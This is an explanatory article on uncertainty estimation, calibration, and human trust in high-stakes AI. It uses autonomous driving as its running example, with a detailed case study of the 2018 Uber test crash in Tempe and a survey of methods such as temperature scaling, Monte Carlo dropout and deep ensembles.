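# Uncertainty and trust in autonomous driving and other high-stakes AI

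## Uncertainty, calibration, trust and reliance

Automated systems that drive cars, read medical scans or advise people on decisions sometimes make mistakes. Many of them can attach an uncertainty estimate to an output, which is a number that expresses how likely the output is to be wrong or how far off it may be. The most common form is a confidence score, the system's stated probability that its output is correct. Software can respond to the estimate by slowing a car down, handing control to a person or asking for help, and people can use it to judge how much to rely on the system. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied how software uses these estimates, while psychologists of automation have mostly studied how people use them. The two groups use the same terms but don't always mean the same things by them.

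Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h along a foggy road. Its front camera picks up a grey, upright shape near the kerb, about 40 metres ahead. The object detector, a neural network that finds and labels things in the camera image, labels the shape "person" with a confidence of 0.6. The shape may be a person or a signpost. The car covers 14 metres every second, so it has little time to decide what to do. The right decision depends on where the doubt comes from and how reliable the 0.6 is.

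### Two sources of doubt

Fog scatters light, so the image may not contain enough detail to distinguish a coat from a post. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Or the image may be good enough, but the network's training data included few such scenes because its developers used pictures from sunny days. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

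In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili can only give each answer a 50% chance, as with the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, but the uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric and remains until the coin lands.

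The two cases call for different responses. If the image is ambiguous, the car should slow down and look again from closer up, or check the shape against its radar. If the network has never learned what people look like in fog, a second look with the same network may be no better than the first. Slowing down is still prudent, but the developer has to fix the underlying problem by collecting pictures of foggy roads, or keep the car out of fog until someone has collected them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may not matter to a system that must answer at once, because only the total uncertainty counts then. It matters when a system can decline to make a decision or can delay it, as a car with 40 metres to spare can do briefly.

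How would anyone tell the two apart from the outside? The usual method compares several models that fit the training data about equally well. Say there are two. If both give the shape a 0.5 chance of being a person, they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but now the models disagree, and disagreement suggests that the training data never settled the matter. The standard measure puts this in terms of entropy, H, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess and 0 for a certainty:

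total (entropy of the average) = aleatoric (average of the entropies) + epistemic (what is left over)

When the models agree, the sum is 1 = 1 + 0. When they disagree, each model on its own has an entropy of 0.47, so the sum is 1 = 0.47 + 0.53, and slightly more than half of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

Much of the field took up this vocabulary from Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They also checked whether the two parts of uncertainty behave as their definitions require. They trained a network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs, using a quarter, half, and then all of the training images. The epistemic part (here a variance) fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric part stayed near 0.5. When they showed the fully trained network indoor scenes instead, the epistemic part rose to 4.87 and the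 aleatoric part did not rise. Epistemic uncertainty therefore seems able to signal unfamiliar conditions, as a car would need when it first meets fog. Kendall and Gal began their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that a high uncertainty estimate might have averted the crash, but their experiments did not test this.

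The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has not held up well, partly because the labels depend on the equipment. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap heavily when the model has one measurement and separate cleanly when it gets a second. A thermal camera could do the same for the shape in the fog, so a new sensor may remove doubt that no quantity of ordinary pictures would. But the added measurement makes the learning problem harder and requires more data, so epistemic uncertainty replaces some of the aleatoric uncertainty.

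A second difficulty is that "more data" is ambiguous, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves. Put roughly in driving terms, if a fleet drives only in clear weather and its recordings carry no information about how people look in fog, a million more clear-weather images leave the uncertainty about a shape in fog unchanged. In the simplest version of the construction, one observation from the fog removes all of it. The standard measure classes this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, but the textbook definition does not, because it defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data removes. No classification can satisfy both. Young also shows that when the fleet meets a little fog, the number of images needed grows in inverse proportion to fog's share of the data. If one image in 10,000 shows fog, a thousand more images barely reduce the uncertainty.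 The advice to collect data is therefore useful only if it means collecting data from the conditions where the model is weak.

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. Suppose training has narrowed the candidates to two models, one certain that the shape is a person and the other certain that it is not. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty is maximal on one definition, because the models could not disagree more, and close to zero on another, because only two candidates remain. The use of epistemic scores to detect unfamiliar inputs is also in doubt. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, for methods built on the entropy split, aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic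 scores did.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many distinct quantities, and they list Kendall and Gal's table of variances among the sources of confusion. They propose starting with the decision to be made, assigning a loss to each possible mistake, finding the action with the lowest expected loss, and using that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. This seems right for driving, although the two terms are still useful for asking what to do next.

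Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, imagine a cancer test in which missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. We can apply the same ratio to the car in the fog by assigning a loss of 100 to hitting a person and 1 to braking for a signpost. If the chance of a person is 5%, driving on has an expected loss of 5 and braking 0.95, so the car should brake. Braking is better whenever the chance is above about 1%, so a score of 0.6 clearly favours braking. This calculation assumes that when the score is 0.05, a person is present five times in a hundred.

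### Calibration

A model whose scores carry that meaning is calibrated, so its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. More generally, a prediction with stated confidence p should have probability p of being right, for every p between 0 and 1.

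Take a detector that has given 90% confidence to 1,000 detections, and suppose 800 of them are right. The gap is 10 percentage points and the model is overconfident. Now add 3,000 detections at 60% confidence, of which 1,740 are right. That is 58%, a gap of 2 points. Expected calibration error averages such gaps, weighting each by its share of the detections:

ECE = Σ (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

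Here a quarter of the detections have a gap of 10 points and three quarters have a gap of 2, so the error is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 points, usually written 0.04. Real scores can take any value, so researchers first sort the detections into bins of similar confidence. The average can hide large gaps. A planner that decides whether to brake based on the 90% scores is using scores that are off by 10 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap as well.

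A worse problem for a car is that a detector's calibration can improve while it misses more people. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. This difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift. In fog, the detectors' overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on people fell by 9 to 13 percent. At night, overall accuracy fell by half or more. YOLOv8m, a mid-sized model, found 54% of the people in the clear images but only 32% of those in the night images, while its calibration error fell from 0.020 to 0.014.

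A detector can miss pedestrians and still be well calibrated, because calibration error covers only the boxes that it draws. The planning software receives a confidence score for a shape in the fog only if the detector draws a box around it. The clear and adverse scenes also come from two separate image collections, so weather may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Not every design was well calibrated. DETR, a different type of detector, had a calibration error of 0.44 even in clear weather, and the error reached 0.58 at night.

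### Discrimination

A second limit of calibration is that a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model gives every detection a confidence of 85%, and 85% of its detections are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong detections have the same score as its right ones. The score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

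Suppose 85% of detections are right, so 150 of every 1,000 are wrong, and people have time to check 150. The flat score is the same for every detection, so they would have to check at random and would find 22 or 23 errors on average. If a score ranked every wrong detection below every right one, they could check the 150 lowest-scoring detections and find all the errors. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for the perfect ranking and 0.5 for the flat score.

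Conversely, confidence scores can rank detections well but be poorly calibrated. If every correct detection scored 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but the calibration error would be about 15 points. An engineer who knew this could separate the two groups with a threshold of 0.97, but a driver who saw "95% sure" on the dashboard would be badly misled, because every detection with that score would be wrong.

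Which property matters depends on the use. A system needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the consequences of braking against those of a collision, and discrimination to choose the most doubtful cases for a person to review. A fixed rule for deferral, which means passing a case from the model to a person, needs some of both. Bhatt and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that calls in a doctor whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. They note that an underconfident model would waste the doctor's time, while an overconfident one would act on predictions it should have deferred. Kendall and Gal offer some early evidence that image networks can rank their own errors, since precision rose steadily as they discarded the most uncertain pixels. They also found that aleatoric and epistemic scores, each used alone, ranked the pixels in much the same way, which is another reason not to rely too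 heavily on the distinction.

### Trust and reliance

When an uncertainty estimate goes to a person instead of a machine, that person's attitude toward the system also matters. The standard account is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person then follows the system, checks it or overrides it.

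Trust in a system does not always match reliance on it. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, the driver in the foggy car may distrust the system but leave it in control because both hands are busy with a phone. Experimenters therefore cannot measure trust just by recording whether drivers brake, or tell from a questionnaire what drivers will do on the road.

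Overtrust is trusting a system more than its performance justifies, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the related habit of automation bias, in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence against it. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trusting a system less than its performance justifies. It leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

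Appropriate trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See break this down into three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that the level of trust should fit the level of capability. Engineers use the same word for a model's scores, but here it describes a person's attitude. The second is resolution, which means that a large change in capability should produce a correspondingly large change in trust. A driver whose trust dips only slightly when the car loses half its ability to detect people has poor resolution. The third is specificity, which has two kinds. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately, for instance relying on the car to keep its lane in fog but not to spot pedestrians. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes over time, dropping as the car enters a fog bank and returning on the far side.

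A driver who always feels 85% sure of the car may be right on average, but that feeling will not help the driver decide when to take the wheel. Model scores can have much the same problem. People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught only 18.7%.

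Human trust does not seem to have much temporal specificity by nature. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), volunteers watched a simulated car pass ten intersections, in sunshine or in fog and snow, and rated their trust after each. Trust fell sharply the first time the car braked late and hard. When the car went back to braking smoothly, trust recovered more slowly than it had first built up. A group the researchers call "confident" began with higher trust than the "skeptical" group and lost it more slowly. The volunteers sat at home with a keyboard, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust was largely missing.

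### Telling people about uncertainty

If trust lags behind capability, one obvious response is to tell people how sure the system is in each case. Bhatt and colleagues made the general argument for this. Work on transparency had concentrated on explaining the reasons for a model's output, but they observed that these reasons may not show whether the output is wrong or whether the model has enough information for the task. An uncertainty estimate addresses that directly. They added that the estimate must be calibrated, because otherwise it gives people false information.

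Bhatt and colleagues left open whether showing uncertainty would produce appropriate trust, because there was little research on the question and theory supported both answers. People who go by a quick impression rather than reasoning through the numbers might take the mere presence of an uncertainty figure as a sign of honest developers or of an unreliable product. Even correct figures can lead people to dismiss a model. In their medical example, a model predicts the stage of a cancer with wide 95% intervals, which may include early disease for many healthy patients. Doctors who see this repeatedly may come to override the model every time. People can also misunderstand the figures. In a survey that Bhatt and colleagues cite, 20% of German and American respondents could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the largest risk. Verbal descriptions are misunderstood too. Readers of climate reports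 took "very likely" to mean around 60% when the intended meaning was more than 90%. Bhatt and colleagues stress that the aim is appropriate trust, and that more trust is not always better. Researchers have since run experiments on drivers and people receiving advice to find out how uncertainty figures affect them.

How an uncertainty estimate is used also depends on who receives it. The planning software receives it many times a second and chooses a speed and a path. Driving research has also used the estimate after the perception step has finished, and *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) lists predicting crashes and detecting distribution shift among the main uses of this kind.

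How a driver can use the information depends on whether the driver must watch the road. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time, so a driver warned about the foggy shape can look harder or brake. At Level 3, the system monitors the road while it is engaged, and the driver must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving. A driver who was reading needs that signal well before the last 40 metres. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within stated places and conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits.

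A driverless car may refer uncertain cases to remote assistance staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path but do not drive it directly. For example, a worker might look at the camera image and decide whether a shape is a person waiting to cross or a post the car can pass.

A single score of 0.6 is of little use to developers and regulators. A developer looks at thousands of such scores to decide what data to collect next, whether to bar the car from driving in fog, and whether the system is fit for release. A regulator decides whether to allow the car on public roads and whether to restrict it after a crash. To make those decisions, the regulator needs to know how often shapes with a score of 0.6 turned out to be people, and how many people in fog got no score.

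## The fatal Uber test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The sensors detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. The system therefore had about twice as long to react as the car in the fog.

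### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed those seconds from the car's logs. Its final report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. The driving system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other" and used the label to predict where the object would go, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

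| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
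| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. The object was Herzberg, who was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass her.

The software now registered an emergency but did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay that it called action suppression. For that second, or until the operator took over, the software withheld braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

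Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. After the delay, the car would brake to avoid a collision only if braking within those limits would prevent it. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Stopping short of Herzberg required more than the limits allowed, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already lost a few miles per hour, mainly because it was slowing for a planned right turn.

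### How the changing labels hid her path

The software predicted an object's path from its assumed goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on how the software had labeled the object. The software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

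Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object with only one known position. A few consecutive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. If the new label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software assigned her a goal and so predicted that she would move along the left lane.

Such frequent label changes were evidence that the system could not reliably identify the object, but its planner treated the latest label as certain. The system therefore made a series of definite predictions, none of which put Herzberg in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB notes that the software generated several possible trajectories for each object, but these were all based on the current label. Neither report includes confidence scores, so the classifier may have output a measure of its uncertainty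 that the planner ignored.

A planner could have kept the doubt and used it. As an illustration, which is not a finding of the NTSB, suppose that 3.9 seconds before the impact a planner gives a 60% chance to a vehicle travelling along the next lane, 30% to a stationary object and 10% to something crossing the road. Take the losses from the fog example, 100 for hitting a person and 1 for braking unnecessarily:

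expected loss of driving on = 0.10 × 100 = 10

expected loss of braking = 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

The planner should brake, even though it assigns crossing the lowest probability of the three. The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres a second. Braking at 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's braking limit, would have stopped it in about 73 metres, including the distance covered while the brakes built up.

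Keeping the history would also have improved the estimate. Suppose that the next few positions show the object half a metre closer to the car's lane, and that this movement is ten times as likely if the object is crossing as under either of the other hypotheses. The chance of crossing then rises from 10% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%. A planner that discards the earlier positions cannot make this update.

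The example understates the risk of braking. In the 18 months before the crash, other drivers ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, and a car that braked for every ambiguous shape might have been hit more often. Uber did allow for doubt in one place, action suppression, which delayed braking in case an alarm was false. In the four seconds before that delay, doubt about what the object was had no effect on the car's speed.

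### What the operator knew

Uber gave Vasquez three weeks of training, which included practice with pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It told her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet, which also showed the route and the car's movement. Uber expected her to recognise an emergency without help. The system did not alert her that it kept relabelling an object ahead or that action suppression had begun. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places the alert at the start of the one-second suppression, but the final report places it at the end.

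Vasquez's phone was playing a television show throughout the trip, according to records from the streaming service. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and ended about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its logs show no interaction at that time.

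About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. An alert at first detection might therefore have been early enough even for a distracted operator, while one 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late. This is a guess based on a single response, and an alarm sensitive enough to sound at first detection would also have sounded for many harmless objects.

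Vasquez's inattention was a predictable result of the job. Automation complacency is the decline in performance when people monitor an automated system less closely than they should, and the NTSB cites evidence of it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. People are worse at catching failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its supervisor less effective. The agency had already found overreliance on automation in the May 2016 crash that Kendall and Gal cite. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. In Lee and See's terms, her trust had little chance to be temporally specific, because the car gave no indication that its performance had just worsened.

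Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both tasks to one person. Former operators told Wired for *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) that it had been easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. One of them, Adam Caplinger, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Video showed him still typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he did not remember. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives to ask for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet.

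### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The NTSB also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

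Investigators found that Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and that its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the group had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

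In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors expert Marc Green agrees with the NTSB that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause. He also criticises "automation complacency" as a folk explanation that places the fault in a person's head. His objection has force, because a test programme should not rely on vigilance that predictably fades. Still, streaming a show for the whole trip is more than a lapse of attention, and Uber's rules forbade it.

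Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Competing explanations

The NTSB did not describe the crash as a failure to handle uncertainty. That is an interpretation, and the evidence supports others as well.

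An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The operator's inattention explains why the last safeguard failed, but not why the car failed to avoid Herzberg on its own after tracking her for more than four seconds.

Disabled emergency braking is also a strong explanation for the crash. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed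 ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. A second, independent braking system could therefore have saved Herzberg even if Uber's system had estimated uncertainty no better.

Removing Uber's one-second delay alone would have achieved much less. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, a car that began to slow 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph because too little time remained for the braking to build up.

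The software's failure to account for people crossing outside crosswalks is harder to separate from its handling of uncertainty. It did not assign these pedestrians a goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so a stable, correct label might have been enough to predict the crossing. Conversely, the planner in the illustration brakes only because its developers included crossing among the possibilities. Otherwise, it would have divided its probabilities among the wrong paths.

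Poor handling of uncertainty therefore seems to best explain why the car did nothing while its labels kept changing, but it explains much less about why no other safeguard worked.

### What Uber changed

Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber dropped action suppression, let the car brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

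After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department and began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and that the regulators evaluate them.

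The NTSB reports that when Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed many things at once, it is unclear which change mattered. The test also provides little evidence of how the software would handle uncertainty, because this time it classified her correctly. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it had tested the change on the road only at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was travelling at almost twice that speed.

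## How driving networks estimate their own uncertainty

A planner needs the perception software to give it a probability for each possibility before it can weigh braking against continuing. The investigation of the Tempe crash did not establish whether Uber's classifier produced such probabilities. Engineers can get these probabilities from a neural network in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and how reliable they are in fog, glare or unusual traffic. Driving systems need probabilities for detected objects and predicted paths. A detected object has a label and a box that gives its position and size. A predicted path is a series of future positions of another road user or the car itself.

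### Softmax scores and temperature scaling

The cheapest estimate is one that a classifier already produces. Its last layer gives every label a raw score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of label k = exp(z of label k) ÷ Σ exp(z of each label)

If the shape in the fog gets a logit of 4 for "person" and 1 for "signpost", and there are no other labels, the probability of a person is 95%. The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right, and the probabilities tend to be too high. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence. During part of one of their training runs, the probabilities got worse even as the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%.

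Temperature scaling reduces a network's overconfidence by dividing every logit by a single number T before the softmax. With T = 2, logits of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the probability of a person falls from 95% to 82%. After training, the developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set of images most probable. The search takes a fraction of a second, and the car's computer has to do only one extra division per logit. For a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

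Temperature scaling doesn't change the top label, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, it also preserves the order of the confidence scores, so a wrong detection that outranked a right one still does. It can therefore repair calibration but not discrimination. The method also assumes that the held-out images resemble those the network will meet later, so a T chosen on clear days may not give calibrated scores in other weather.

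Softmax covers only the label. For positions, a network can output a standard deviation σ next to each number. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, trained detectors to do this for the centre of each box by minimising

loss = error² ÷ 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

For an error of 1 metre, the loss is 1.31 when σ is 0.5 metres, 1.15 when σ is 3 metres, and 0.5, its minimum, when σ is 1 metre. The network therefore minimises its loss by matching σ to its typical error. Path predictors can estimate uncertainty in the same way for every future point. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes one, HiVT, that fits a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, to each point.

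*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) reports that most methods that read uncertainty directly from a network's output target aleatoric uncertainty. A network learns its σ from its errors in training, so if the training data contain no fog, it has no examples of how large its errors in fog are. Most of the remaining methods are meant to fill this gap.

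### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and run the same image through the network several times. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the answers vary:

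mean = Σ (probability in each run) ÷ number of runs

variance = Σ (probability in each run − mean)² ÷ (number of runs − 1)

Three runs that give "person" 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Runs of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.25 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.35. When the network predicts a path, each run produces a complete one, and the predicted positions at a given time, such as three seconds ahead, form a cloud. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) summarises each cloud as a covariance matrix, which describes an ellipse around the predicted position. The ellipse can be long in the direction of travel and narrow across it.

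The theoretical case for the method is that a network with dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions instead of fitting a single one. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) credits Gal and Ghahramani with this result. But *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) used the method on particles moving in a flow and found that adding dropout made predictions less accurate. It also objects that it is hard to argue rigorously that the runs sample a true Bayesian posterior, the range of networks that the training data support.

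The practical problem with running several dropout passes is the time they take. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) timed a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph. On a data-centre graphics processor, one ordinary pass took 59 milliseconds and ten dropout passes took 656 milliseconds. The car in the fog travels 0.8 metres during the ordinary pass and 9 metres during the ten dropout passes.

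### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a more direct way to get varied answers. The developer trains several networks of the same design on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and averages their outputs. Each network reaches a different solution, but their outputs should agree where the training data determine the answer and are more likely to differ elsewhere. Ensembles generally do better than dropout, probably because separately trained networks differ from one another more than dropout runs do.

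The disagreement gives the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, through the entropy split. For two labels, the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If five networks all give a shape in fog a 0.5 chance of being a pedestrian, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric.

Now suppose that the five give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. The mean is again 0.5 and the total is again 1 bit. But H(0.99) and H(0.01) are both only 0.08, so

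average entropy = (4 × 0.08 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.26 bits

disagreement = 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits

About three quarters of the uncertainty now counts as epistemic. A planner given only the mean would receive 0.5 in both cases. If all five networks gave 0.99 to a signpost, the total uncertainty would be 0.08 bits and the disagreement would be zero, even though all five were wrong. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, which an ensemble cannot detect.

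Five networks need about five times the training, memory and computing of one. A sub-ensemble needs less because it shares the large part of the network that extracts features from the image and repeats only the final part. Landgraf and colleagues ran ten such final parts in 315 milliseconds. To test the uncertainty estimates, they marked the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image and counted how many of the wrongly labelled pixels fell in it. A random half would contain 50% of them. The half chosen using the entropy of a single network's softmax scores contained 76%, and the half chosen using the sub-ensemble contained 92%, though the sub-ensemble's labels were about 2 points less accurate.

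Ensembles are harder to use for object detection, because each network produces its own list of boxes and software must work out which boxes describe the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks, and separately six dropout passes, on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The matching step often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object. For the camera detector, the ensemble used six times the computing of a single uncorrected network but had a higher calibration error, 9.1% against 8.6%, and lower detection accuracy, 33 points against 38.

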